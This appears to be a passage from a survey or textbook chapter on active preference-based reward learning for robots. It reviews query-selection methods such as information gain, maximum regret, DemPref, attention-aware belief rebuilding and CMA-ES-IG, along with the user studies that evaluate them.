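In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) made the missing comparison with random queries. They had ten people teach a physical Fetch robot a kind of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot didn't have the scores or the targets' locations, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot.

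A weighted sum of speed and angle is a poor reward for this game because its maximum always lies at an extreme of both speed and angle, so it can never make a medium-speed shot towards the middle the best one. The researchers therefore used a Gaussian process, which assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards but doesn't assume a particular formula for the reward. For any trajectory, it estimates the reward and how uncertain that estimate is.

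Their choice model was the probit, a close relative of Bradley-Terry that uses the normal distribution. For trajectories with estimated rewards μ_A and μ_B, the approximate information gain is

gain ≈ h(F[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(2σ² + g)]) − √(c / (c + 2g)) exp[−(μ_A − μ_B)² / (c + 2g)]

Here F is the cumulative normal distribution, σ sets how noisy the teacher is, c is π ln(2) σ², and g is the variance of the robot's estimate of the reward difference between A and B. If the two estimated rewards are equal, the formula simplifies to 1 − √(c / (c + 2g)). If A and B are identical, their reward difference is known to be zero, so g and the gain are both zero. If they are different trajectories with equal estimated rewards, g can be large, and the gain then approaches 1 bit, because either trajectory could turn out to be much better and the teacher probably knows which.

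Each participant answered 15 queries for each of three methods, plus five random queries that the researchers held back to test the learned rewards. The 50 queries came in shuffled order. The robot then played the best shot according to each reward, and the participant rated it from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good).

| Mean (standard error) | Gaussian process, active queries | Gaussian process, random queries | Weighted sum, active queries |
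|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test queries | 0.74 (0.04) | 0.62 (0.06) | 0.62 (0.07) |
| Rating of final shot, 1 to 9 | 6.9 (0.6) | 5.1 (0.7) | 3.4 (0.7) |

The active Gaussian process was significantly better than each of the others on both measures (p < 0.05). Its advantage over random queries with the same reward model is the clearest evidence here that choosing queries well helps people teach a real robot. Testing on random queries should, if anything, have favoured the method that trained on them. But ten people answered only five test queries each, so the difference in accuracy amounts to about six of 50 answers. Participants were also following scores they had written down, which is probably easier than judging how a handover feels.

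The weighted sum also received well-chosen queries but still produced the worst shots, because no answer could make it give the highest reward to a target in the middle. It did well only when someone's favourite target was near the edge. The Gaussian process is more flexible, but it did worse than a weighted sum in simulations that Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) ran with scripted teachers for *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*. These simulations used a swimming robot with ten features and a true reward that was linear, and the Gaussian process was still improving after 200 queries.

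The measured benefit of active queries also depends on the test set. Most of the randomly generated driving trajectories just shuffled back and forth, and in most of the tossing ones the robot missed the capsule. The researchers note that random queries can look as good as active ones, or better, if the test set is mostly such trajectories. They tested on a deliberately varied set instead. That is reasonable if the robot needs to rank unusual behaviours correctly, but it makes the advantage larger than it would be on typical samples from the bank.

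### Looking for good behaviour instead of exact weights

Information gain counts all knowledge about the reward equally, including knowledge that would never change what the robot does. In the earlier cup example, both candidate teachers liked handover C best, but asking the teacher to compare A and B would still yield about 0.34 bits. If the robot only needs to hand over the cup well in that scene, it can skip the question and perform C.

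In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) designed a selection rule around this point. They sampled 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated driving task and found that the errors in the weights were spread evenly, while the errors in the resulting behaviour fell into a few clusters, meaning that many different weights produced almost the same driving.

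Their method works with costs, where lower is better, and measures regret as a ratio instead of a difference. Let P be the best trajectory for weights w_P and Q the best trajectory for weights w_Q. The regret of using P when the teacher's weights are really w_Q is

r(P, w_Q) = cost of P under w_Q / cost of Q under w_Q

A value of 1 means that P would be just as good for that teacher, and a value of 2 means that it would cost twice as much as necessary. The software samples a set of weight vectors, computes the best trajectory for each, and shows the teacher the pair that maximises

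p(w_P) p(w_Q) [r(P, w_Q) + r(Q, w_P)]

where p is the probability of each vector given the answers so far. The query therefore consists of two plausible behaviours that would be the most costly to confuse. The rule used by Katz and colleagues also paired likely candidates, but it looked for weights that were far apart, which doesn't ensure that the behaviours differ.

Wilde and colleagues tested maximum regret only with scripted teachers, over ten queries and 200 runs per task, and compared it with the 2019 information-gain method. On the driving task with four features, information gain learned more accurate weights, but the final driving was about equally good. With more driving features, information gain made little progress after the sixth query and ended with a median cost about 5% above the best possible. Maximum regret brought both the mean and median excess cost close to zero by the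 eighth query. The biggest difference came in a navigation task with 19 weights, 18 of them for areas that the teacher might want the robot to use or avoid. Almost every maximum-regret run found the best route within five queries, although the learned weights were as poor as those from information gain.

The queries also looked easier under the choice model. On the four-feature driving task, scripted teachers chose the option that was better for them with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 under information gain. The gap was smaller with more driving features (0.96 against 0.92), and both methods reached 0.99 in navigation. These probabilities measure how far apart the options were in the scripted teacher's cost function. The researchers called for a user study to test whether the method was practical.

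One objection to this approach is that a reward should also work in scenes the robot hasn't asked about. Wilde and colleagues tested this by taking learned driving rewards and changing where the other car started. The error in behaviour in the training scene predicted the error in the new scenes well (correlation 0.92), while the error in the weights predicted it only weakly (0.28). In navigation, neither predicted the error in new scenes when the start and goal changed. A driving feature such as average speed matters in every scene, but the penalty for a particular area matters only on journeys that could pass through it. A robot that stops asking once it has found one good route may therefore not have learned the penalties for areas along other routes.

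The method also needs a planner that can quickly find the best trajectory for any weights. Bıyık and colleagues point out that in many applications this means training the robot by reinforcement learning, which is too slow to repeat many times for a single query. Their alternative still uses information gain to choose queries, but makes one of the two options the trajectory that currently looks best. This suits problems such as finding a comfortable exoskeleton gait, where nobody needs to know which of two uncomfortable gaits is worse.

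In simulations with scripted teachers, this variant reduced regret fastest at first on the driving and swimming tasks and did about as well as ordinary information gain on the simpler tossing task. It took 0.12 seconds to choose a query from 1,000 trajectories, whereas searching for both options took more than 80 seconds. However, the robot may wrongly dismiss part of the range and never return to it. Ordinary information gain eventually reached lower regret on the driving task, but the variant stayed ahead for all 200 queries on the swimming task. Fixing one option also worsened predictions about trajectories in general, so it is a poor choice when the robot needs to learn the whole reward.

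### Whether a large feature difference is an easy choice

Information gain estimates the teacher's uncertainty entirely from the choice model. Dennler and colleagues showed that, for two trajectories whose features differ by x = Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂), the robot is most uncertain about the answer when x is at right angles to its best estimate of the weights, because the two options then have equal estimated rewards. The teacher's estimated uncertainty is lowest when the two trajectories are as far apart as possible in feature space. Information gain therefore assumes that people find it easier to choose between trajectories whose features are further apart.

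The choice model's noise setting determines how far apart two behaviours must be for the software to expect a reliable answer. In the plate example, raising the rationality coefficient from 1 to 50 makes the software treat the teacher as extremely precise. The pairs 4.9 versus 5.1 and 2.5 versus 7.5 then both score more than 0.99 bits, so the rule again barely distinguishes between them. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is limited by the accuracy of its model of the person. They derive a version that learns the noise setting along with the reward, but it requires more computation.

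A single noise setting may not be enough, because people may notice some features more easily than others. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates several kinds of error that the usual model combines. In one, mistakes become more likely as two trajectories get closer in feature space. In another, they depend on which features differ, since people may struggle to judge differences in features that affect how stable a movement looks. These models generate scripted mistakes and are not measurements of people, but they describe a gap in the standard approach. Moving a cup ten centimetres further from someone's face and tilting it by a few degrees could be the same size in standard deviations, yet one change could be easier to see.

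*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), a paper on walking robots, points out that people may struggle to choose between two trajectories that are equally good or equally bad, even though they can tell them apart. Choosing queries by information gain helps avoid such pairs, but less reliably as the robot learns. Suppose two handovers have the same clearance and differ by three standard deviations in levelness. Early on, the candidate weights on clearance and levelness might be (0.5, 0.87), for a teacher who strongly wants the cup level, and (0.5, −0.87), for one who strongly wants it tipped. Either teacher would give the expected answer 93% of the time, and the information gain is 0.64 bits. Later, the remaining candidates might be (0.98, 0.17) and (0.98, −0.17). The difference in levelness is as visible as before, but the teacher hardly cares about it and would give the expected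 answer only 62% of the time, so the gain falls to about 0.05 bits.

Wilde and colleagues' driving simulations show a similar decline. When questions were chosen by information gain, the first was very easy for the scripted teachers, but by the third the median probability of a correct answer had dropped to 0.9 and the spread had widened considerably. A robot will tend to run out of easy questions as it asks more, whichever features it uses.

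Favouring pairs that differ mainly in one feature can make queries clearer. Bıyık and colleagues did this by subtracting a penalty from the information gain, with a smaller penalty when the largest feature difference stood out from the rest. They tested this only with scripted teachers, so it is unclear how much it would help a person.

On a physical robot, the stored features may not match the movement the teacher sees. Differences in manufacturing, among other things, can make a real arm deviate from the recorded trajectory. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) simulated this by adding random errors to eight features, then measured alignment after 100 queries. How much the errors mattered depended on how the features had been learned. Such errors are particularly likely to cause problems when the software selects a pair for a small but informative difference, because the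 robot's inaccuracy may hide or reverse that difference.

Finally, a teacher who can see every difference may still not consider them all. Merker and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry model does not normally account for attention explicitly. It treats the answer as a judgement of the whole reward, even if the teacher was watching the cup and never looked at the laptop.

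## Starting from demonstrations and telling the teacher what to look at

A comparison between two behaviours conveys at most one bit, so a robot with a uniform starting belief needs several answers to work out roughly what the teacher wants. A demonstration can provide that rough idea at once. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) proposed DemPref, in which the teacher first demonstrates the task and then answers comparisons that refine the robot's belief. Bıyık and colleagues (2020) extended DemPref, mainly by choosing the comparisons for information gain instead of volume removal.

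### Turning demonstrations into a belief

The Bradley-Terry model treats an answer as a noisy choice between two trajectories. DemPref treats a demonstration as a noisy choice from all the trajectories the teacher could have produced:

P(demonstration ξ | w) ∝ exp(β w·Φ(ξ))

Here w·Φ(ξ) is the trajectory's reward and β is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. After demonstrations ξ₁ to ξ_L, the starting belief is

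b₀(w) ∝ exp(β w·[Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξ_L)])

for every weight vector of length one or less. In other words, the software adds up the features of the demonstrations and favours weights that point in the direction of the total. A complete version would also divide by a sum over every possible trajectory, which varies with w, but DemPref leaves this out and so avoids a costly calculation. Palan and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.1 for demonstrations and 5 for comparisons, which makes the software trust a demonstration much less than a comparison for the same difference in reward.

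In simulations with a scripted teacher, a robot that started from one demonstration needed ten queries to reach the same alignment that, without the demonstration, took 30 queries for driving, 35 for a moon-landing game and 20 for reaching with a Fetch arm. These figures are a rough guide to the reduction in queries, because they come from eight runs per task with one hand-picked reward each, and from queries chosen by volume removal.

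Starting with three demonstrations instead of one improved learning in the landing game and, for the first few queries, in driving, but it slowed learning on the simulated Fetch. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the Fetch demonstrations, which came from a planning program for which the task was harder than the other two. The formula treats demonstrations as independent, so repeated mistakes add up. In the earlier cup example, suppose a teacher who cares only about a level cup can't steer the arm well and demonstrates handover A, which is wide but tipped. With a coefficient of 0.5, one such demonstration raises the probability of "mostly clearance" from 50% to 73%, and three raise it to 95%.

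A poor demonstration can still be useful if the robot keeps showing it to the teacher. In a variant called iterated correction, the teacher ranks two new trajectories and their own demonstration in each query. The winner replaces the demonstration in the next query, so every query includes at least one reasonable option. With a scripted teacher and a deliberately bad demonstration, the robot learned as much from ten of these queries as from about 20 ordinary ones in the landing game. In driving, it learned more from ten of them than from 25 ordinary ones. The benefit was smaller when the demonstration was good. Palan and colleagues did not test this variant with people.

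Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should come before questions, because a demonstration carries the same information whenever the teacher gives it, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing one. Their proof is sound for a single query. For a series, it also assumes that choosing the best query at each step produces a series at least as good as any other, which is not guaranteed when queries are chosen by information gain. They tested the order on four simulated tasks, with 100 random rewards per task and a scripted teacher who gave a perfect demonstration. Demonstrating first was consistently better, but the differences were small.

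### What people gained on the Fetch

The 15 people in the Fetch study taught the physical robot to reach for a target while avoiding a block and keeping its gripper low. The researchers tested one demonstration plus 15 comparisons against five demonstrations alone because a scripted teacher had reached similar alignment with both. They then trained the robot in simulation on each learned reward and had the real Fetch perform the task three times, with the objects in a new arrangement.

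Participants preferred DemPref, and the robot it produced, by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.02 for both). The robot that had learned only from demonstrations often didn't try to reach the target. In several cases, it had learned to avoid the block too strongly. This did little harm in the training layout, but in one test layout the block was closer to the arm, and the robot stayed away from the target to avoid the block. Palan and colleagues expect that more varied training layouts and better features would have helped.

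The study shows that comparisons can correct errors left by demonstrations. Because nobody in it taught the robot by comparisons alone, we can't tell how many comparisons a person's demonstration saves. If the saving of ten queries on the simulated Fetch also held for people, each teacher would have waited about seven and a half minutes less, at 45 seconds per query. But teachers had to learn the keyboard controls. The whole procedure took about 30 minutes per person.

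Some of the comparisons also seem to have been wasteful. In one sample query that Palan and colleagues published, the arm moves jerkily towards the target in one option and away from it in the other. A single demonstration should have been enough to settle that choice.

### Features that people demonstrate carelessly

Someone guiding an arm across a cluttered table has to keep the cup upright, stay low, and avoid both a laptop and a person, all at once. Few people can attend to everything, so some features get less care than others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

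P(demonstration ξ | w) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + β_d w_dΦ_d(ξ))

If the teacher pays no attention to the laptop, the β for laptop distance is zero, and every weight on that feature explains the demonstrations equally well. DemPref uses a single β for all features, so it treats the careless movement as evidence that the teacher doesn't mind movement near the laptop or even likes it.

The robot then has to unlearn this. In the cup example, one bad demonstration left "level cup only" at 27%. If the teacher now correctly picks the level handover B over A, that probability rises to only 58%, whereas it would have reached 79% had it started at 50%. Passing 79% takes a second, equally informative answer. A robot that is confidently wrong may also choose poor questions, because it bases its choice on its own uncertainty.

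Merker and colleagues detect which features a teacher neglected by measuring how much each feature varies across about ten demonstrations. A teacher who is watching the cup keeps it at nearly the same angle every time, while the distance to an unwatched laptop varies. Some features vary more than others regardless of attention, so the software needs a reference for each one. To get these references, they simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied with and without attention. The software then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the variation in the real demonstrations.

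A feature can vary because the teacher neglected it or because it doesn't matter. Variation alone doesn't show which, so a large language model (GPT-5.2) first uses a description of the task to remove features that a typical person would consider unimportant, such as the distance to a fork.

### Asking for more demonstrations

In May 2026, Merker and colleagues had the robot name the neglected feature and ask for new demonstrations. Twelve people physically moved a real Franka arm carrying a mug. They gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current best attempt, or after hearing a sentence that named the feature.

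On average, the normalised reward rose by 0.021 after the sentence, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's attempt (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). This result depended on the software having information about what people had attended to. When it gave every feature in the new demonstrations equal weight, the reward fell by 0.017 even after the sentence. When it was set to treat people in all three conditions as having focused on the neglected feature, the differences between conditions were no longer significant.

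People who heard the sentence also took less care over everything else. When it mentioned the distance to the person, the distance to the laptop varied more than three times as much between participants as without guidance. Demonstrations became less consistent even on the named feature, because "I am uncertain how to handle" a distance can reasonably be understood in two ways. Some participants showed the robot a safe working distance and moved closer to the object than before, while others moved as far away as they could. The sentence did not significantly reduce perceived workload either, perhaps because people still had to move the same arm the same number of times.

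### Rebuilding the belief before asking

In their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues kept the diagnosis but replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. Their method works as follows:

1. The software computes a belief from the demonstrations in the usual way and approximates it with a Gaussian, which has a mean and a spread for each weight.
2. It sorts the features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. The language model votes ten times on each feature, and a majority can mark it as irrelevant. The variation test then separates neglected features from well-taught ones.
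3. It rebuilds the belief separately for each group. It keeps what the demonstrations revealed about well-taught features, discards what they seemed to reveal about neglected ones, and pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero.
4. It chooses comparisons by information gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the best-scoring pairs tend to differ in those.
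5. It tells the teacher which feature is in doubt and asks them to focus on it. When it updates the belief, it assumes that the teacher ignored everything else.

Suppose a coffee-carrying robot has one feature of each kind. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Feature | Group | Weight after demonstrations | Weight in the rebuilt belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | Well taught | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
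| Distance from person | Neglected | −0.1 ± 0.1 | Any value equally likely |
| Distance from apple | Irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 0 ± 0.11 |

The robot had inferred from the demonstrations that being close to the person was slightly good. The rebuilt belief drops that conclusion without assuming the opposite. For the apple, the software takes the median precision (one divided by the squared standard deviation) of the well-taught weights, which is 100 here, and multiplies it by the share of votes for "irrelevant". Nine votes out of ten give a precision of 90, or a standard deviation of about 0.11. If fewer of the language model's votes were for "irrelevant", the pull towards zero would be weaker.

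Merker and colleagues tested the rebuilt belief in two simulated scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. Each scene had four features that mattered and four that didn't. A scripted teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the important features, then answered comparisons. The researchers measured normalised reward, which they defined as the average true reward of the 20 trajectories the robot ranks highest, scaled by the range of true rewards in the test set.

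Across all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the rebuilt belief was 13.0% better than the ordinary one after five queries and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four queries in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The same method kept the real Franka arm's knife away from the cat in the kitchen.

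Comparisons with other versions of the method suggest that much of the improvement comes from discarding false conclusions before the first question. Using a Gaussian without rebuilding it worked less well than using the ordinary belief, so the approximation itself did some harm. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped, but less than the full method. Keeping the misleading belief and aiming the questions at the neglected features was also slower than the full method.

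Sorting errors reduce the benefit. When the software wrongly marked a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and ranked trajectories worse until the teacher's answers replaced that information. The scripted teacher also ignored neglected features completely. A person is more likely to give them some attention, so neglect may be harder to detect and the method may discard useful information from the demonstrations.

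### The rebuilt belief and the explanation with 12 people

To separate the effects of the belief and the explanation, Merker and colleagues ran a two-by-two study in which 12 people tried all four combinations. Participants watched pairs of simulated coffee-carrying movements side by side, replayed them as often as they liked, and clicked the one they preferred. In each condition, they answered ten queries with distance to the laptop neglected and ten with distance to the person neglected. For the explanation, the researchers added one instruction before each set of queries, telling people which distance the robot was uncertain about and asking them to focus on it.

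Both changes improved the reward after ten queries (p < 0.001 for each). Either one alone was significantly better than neither, and they helped by similar amounts. Together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (interaction p = 0.002).

| | Ordinary belief | Rebuilt belief | Ordinary belief, explanation | Rebuilt belief, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload, 0 to 100 | 24.7 | 25.1 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
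| Mean preference rank (1 is best) | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

Only the explanation made the task feel easier. It lowered perceived workload (p = 0.002), made the choices easier (p = 0.002) and helped people understand what each query was meant to teach the robot (p = 0.026). Rebuilding the belief had no detectable effect on any of these, so questions that are better for the robot may not feel better to the person answering them.

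Participants tended to rank the conditions with an explanation higher, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.23). They also did not feel that the explanation made the queries cover the important parts of the task better. Some liked a cue about where to look. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features without help.

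The reward results are strong for a study of 12 people, but the researchers had removed several difficulties that a teacher at home would face. Before every condition, they told participants the four objectives, which included staying away from the laptop and the person. They also showed them three good trajectories. Someone who then hears "focus on distance to the laptop" only has to pick the movement that stays further away. The study therefore shows that people can report an assigned goal more accurately when they are told what to focus on. It provides less evidence about personal preferences, where the teacher may first have to decide how close to the laptop is too close.

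The participants also gave no demonstrations. A scripted demonstrator had taught the robot carelessly in advance, and everyone started from the same flawed belief. The researchers supplied the correct sorting of features, so the study did not test whether the software could work out what a real person had neglected. The method's explanation changes both what the teacher looks at and how the software interprets the answer. The two-by-two results don't separate these effects, and in the May study the change in interpretation accounted for much of the benefit.

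### When focused answers stop helping

In simulation, explanations helped most at the beginning. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the reward peaked after a few focused queries and then declined. Adding explanations to the ordinary belief eventually gave worse results than leaving them out, in both scenes and whether one or two features had been neglected.

Merker and colleagues trace this to the cap on the length of the weight vector. Suppose a teacher cares equally about four features, so each true weight is 0.5. The robot's estimate of the neglected feature's weight starts around zero and grows as the teacher answers queries. If it reaches 0.9, the other three estimates can only be about 0.25 each, because the squares of all four can't add up to more than one. The robot would then treat the formerly neglected feature as more than three times as important as any of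 the others.

Focused answers can't correct the imbalance. A teacher who looks only at the laptop will nearly always choose the movement that stays further from it, and under the Bradley-Terry model, consistent answers like these favour ever larger weights. For the robot to learn how much laptop distance matters compared with a level cup, the teacher must consider both while choosing between a movement that stays further from the laptop and one that keeps the cup more level. The update for focused queries ignores the cup, so the robot would learn nothing about the trade-off even if a focused query showed those two movements.

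A further problem with the ordinary belief is that focused answers also give no direct information about irrelevant features. If the demonstrations happened to pass close to an apple, the robot may keep believing that the teacher likes apples.

An obvious remedy is to ask the teacher to focus on the neglected feature first and then go back to considering every feature. Merker and colleagues suggest this but leave it to future work. They point out that broadening attention is easy to simulate, but only studies with people can show when to do it and whether changing the instructions partway through makes the task harder. The study also stopped at ten queries, so it doesn't show whether people's focused answers would eventually have made the reward worse.

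### Effort compared with guiding the arm

The argument for replacing extra demonstrations with comparisons depends on comparisons being less work. Merker and colleagues checked this by measuring the workload in their explanation conditions against the workload that the May participants reported after hearing an explanation and guiding the real arm. Each group had 12 people.

| NASA-TLX, 0 to 100 | Comparisons in simulation | Demonstrations on the real arm | p |
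|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Clicking a button is less physically demanding than moving a robot arm. The groups were too small to estimate the difference in overall workload precisely. The reported statistics imply a 95% range from about 18 points lower for comparisons to about 4 points higher. Most of the observed difference came from physical demand, so there is little sign that comparing movements took less thought than demonstrating them.

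The amount of teaching also differed. Participants in the May study gave three demonstrations per feature, each lasting about 17 seconds, while those in the two-by-two study answered ten queries per feature and could replay each pair. Different people took part in each study, and the researchers did not compare the rewards the two groups taught. The lower physical demand may be reason enough to use comparisons if a teacher finds it difficult or painful to move an arm. For other teachers, the choice depends on how much the robot learns per minute from each method, which the workload scores don't measure.

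## Choosing queries that let the teacher see progress

The robot's queries also give teachers an impression of what it has learned. That impression can be wrong when queries are chosen for information gain, which doesn't take it into account. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm putting away dishes. It has learned to stack the plates, but not how high above the table to carry them. An informative query might show one trajectory that stays low and stacks the plates, and another that stays high and leaves them unstacked. The teacher sees the plates end up in different places and concludes that the robot still hasn't learned where they go.

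The researchers wrote in a 2021 preprint that people often find such questions arbitrary and misleading. They changed "often find" to "may find" in the published article, which is safer because their studies with physical robots were small.

### Scoring what a query reveals

*Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, a 2014 survey, listed two goals for a robot's questions, one of which was to inform the teacher about the robot's uncertainty. Habibian and colleagues later turned this goal into a score that software can maximise.

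The software first summarises what the robot has learned. It draws weight vectors from the belief, finds the best trajectory for each, and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature across those trajectories. In the dish example, all these trajectories stack the plates but carry them at different heights. Ideally, the teacher should infer this summary, z* = (μ, σ).

They then model how the teacher infers it. The model assumes that people expect the options in a query to resemble what the robot has learned:

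P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and standard deviation of the features across the options in query Q. A feature looks learned if it stays the same across the options and still uncertain if it differs. Suppose both features in the dish example run from 0 to 1, and the software can choose between two queries.

| | Distance from stack, mean (spread) | Carrying height, mean (spread) | Likelihood relative to a perfect match |
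|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot has learned | 0 (0) | 0.5 (0.3) | |
| Query 1: options (0, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0.3 (0.3) | 0.5 (0.3) | 0.84 |
| Query 2: options (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8) | 0 (0) | 0.5 (0.3) | 1.00 |

Both queries contrast the same two heights, but only query 2 shows that the robot has learned to stack. The model assumes the teacher remembers the last k queries, so the software multiplies their likelihoods. Three queries like the first would give 0.58.

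A revealing query can still be useless to the robot. If one trajectory starts low and ends high, and the other starts high and ends low, the teacher can see that height is unsettled. However, both have the same average height, so the answer says nothing about which height the teacher prefers. Habibian and colleagues therefore add the two aims together:

score = information gain + λ b_H(z*)

b_H(z*) is the probability that the modelled teacher assigns to the correct summary, and λ sets how much weight that probability gets. The researchers recommend starting with λ = 1. Information gain shrinks as the robot learns, so the revealing term gradually dominates. Their proof of this assumes that the teacher's preferences never change and that the teacher always picks the better option.

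Revealing queries can also expose mistakes that the teacher can't correct by answering. If the robot has wrongly learned to leave the plates by the sink, both options may show it doing so. The teacher will notice, but the robot learns nothing from either choice about where the plates should go.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Habibian and colleagues first tested the model in an online survey of 50 people, who watched videos of a robot arm asking sets of three queries. The software had chosen these queries only to reveal what the robot had learned. The robot was learning how high to move, how far to stay from a ball, and whether to finish above a bowl. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well it had learned each preference. They correctly identified what it had not yet learned, whether that was height alone or both height and distance from the ball (p < 0.001).

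In a second survey of 50 people, showing both unsettled features in the same query worked about as well as showing them one at a time (p = 0.66 for the difference). The researchers expect this not to hold with more than three features.

They then compared selection rules in simulation, with 100 scripted teachers answering 20 queries about a robot arm or a car. Queries chosen only for information gain revealed no more about the robot's learning than random ones, and queries chosen only to reveal that learning taught the robot no faster than random ones. Queries chosen by the combined score did well on both measures. This shows that the two aims are compatible, but it doesn't test the model of the teacher, because the scripted teachers interpreted queries using the same model that the software used to choose them. The scripted teachers also had to remember about three queries, and their understanding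 of the robot did not improve when they remembered only the latest one.

Ten people then taught a physical Fetch robot to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects onto shelves. They answered eight queries per task with each method, without knowing which method they were using. They rated the combined queries as easier to answer, more revealing and better focused than those chosen for information gain alone (p < 0.01 for each). Their ratings of the final behaviour did not differ significantly (p = 0.233). Habibian and colleagues take this to mean that the robot learned equally well with both methods, but a study of ten people could easily miss a modest difference. They also report 78 error degrees of freedom, far more than ten independent people would provide. The analysis may therefore have treated repeated ratings from the same person as independent, which would make the p-values too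 small.

Another ten people took part in a follow-up study with the Fetch. In the sorting task, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to use, and whether to place the cup at the front or back. The researchers prevented it from learning about the cup. After twelve queries chosen for information gain, participants were unsure whether it had learned any of the three preferences. When queries were chosen using the combined score, participants correctly concluded that it had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup (p < 0.001).

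In the stacking task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. The robot typically needed two to four queries to learn the task well enough. People stopped after about six queries with the combined score, but with information gain alone they never became confident enough to stop and answered all twelve. Showing progress therefore roughly halved the number of queries people answered, though there is no sign that the robot learned faster.

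Some participants in these studies were unsure how to answer when one option got the height right and the other got the stacking right. Habibian and colleagues now suspect that a query should vary only one feature when the robot needs information, even if a query that shows what the robot has learned can vary several. Merker and colleagues address the same confusion with spoken cues that name the feature to consider.

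The model also assumes that teachers will think the robot has learned any feature that never varies, but the robot may not have considered that feature. Participants in the Fetch studies were less likely to face this ambiguity, because the researchers asked them about a short list of preferences. It did arise in *EgoAsk* (2026), where people taught household robots about their belongings. The robot's questions reduced the burden of working out what it still needed to know, although overall workload did not change significantly. One participant could answer each question but couldn't tell whether the robot had overlooked other information or didn't need it. *EgoAsk* did not use preference queries, but a teacher comparing trajectories could have the same doubt.

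Robots can also communicate what they have learned through displays, sound or touch. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) found that such feedback can improve people's teaching and increase their trust, particularly when researchers design the learning and the communication together.

### Why informative queries stay mediocre

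Teachers may also see no progress because the options don't get better. Dennler and colleagues explain this geometrically. Suppose every trajectory's features fit inside a ball of radius one, and the weight vector has length one. The best trajectory's features then lie on the surface of the ball in the direction of the weights, giving a reward of 1, and the worst trajectory's features lie on the opposite side, giving a reward of −1.

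As described earlier, information gain favours widely separated options with equal estimated rewards. Options with the same estimated reward r all lie on a flat slice through the ball, at right angles to the estimated weights. The slice is a disc of radius √(1 − r²), so the greatest possible distance between two options on it is

2√(1 − r²)

Two options with an estimated reward of 0.9 can be at most 0.87 apart, while two with an estimated reward of zero can be 2 apart. Choosing options that are far apart therefore favours estimated rewards near zero, halfway between the best and worst in the ball. Early in teaching, the estimated weights may be badly wrong, so some of these options may actually be good. As the estimated weights become more accurate, the options' true rewards also approach zero.

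Suppose the robot has correctly learned that a teacher's weights on clearance and levelness are (0.8, 0.6). The two handovers that differ most while having equal rewards have features (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), and both have a reward of zero. The first stays far from the teacher but tips the cup, while the second keeps the cup level but passes too close. The robot could already perform a handover with features (0.8, 0.6), which has a reward of 1, but the teacher keeps seeing handovers that get one thing wrong.

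### How CMA-ES-IG chooses queries

Dennler and colleagues instead search near the behaviours the teacher has ranked highly, building on an established optimisation method called the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). CMA-ES maintains a normal distribution over feature space. The mean is the centre of the search, and the covariance matrix describes its spread and shape. At each step, CMA-ES draws a few points from the distribution, moves the mean towards those that rank highest, and widens the search in directions that seem to lead to improvement. It needs only a ranking of the points, so the teacher doesn't have to score them.

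The drawback of plain CMA-ES is that most samples fall close to the mean, so a teacher may struggle to tell the options apart. CMA-ES-IG, where IG stands for information gain, spreads them out:

1. The software draws many samples from the current normal distribution.
2. It divides them into as many clusters as there will be options, using K-means, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points.
3. It shows the teacher the behaviour at the centre of each cluster. If the robot has a bank of trajectories, it shows the stored trajectory nearest to each centre.
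4. The teacher ranks the options.
5. The software uses the ranking to update both the belief about the reward weights and the mean and covariance of the search.
6. It repeats these steps until the teacher is satisfied.

Suppose the search for a good cup handover starts at (0, 0), an average handover, and the three options are the cluster centres (1.0, 0.2), (−0.6, 0.9) and (−0.4, −1.1). For a teacher with weights (0.8, 0.6), their rewards are 0.92, 0.06 and −0.98, which average zero. If the update gives 70% of the weight to the top option and 30% to the second, the mean moves to (0.52, 0.41), where the reward is 0.66. The next set of options will be centred there, so the teacher should see an improvement.

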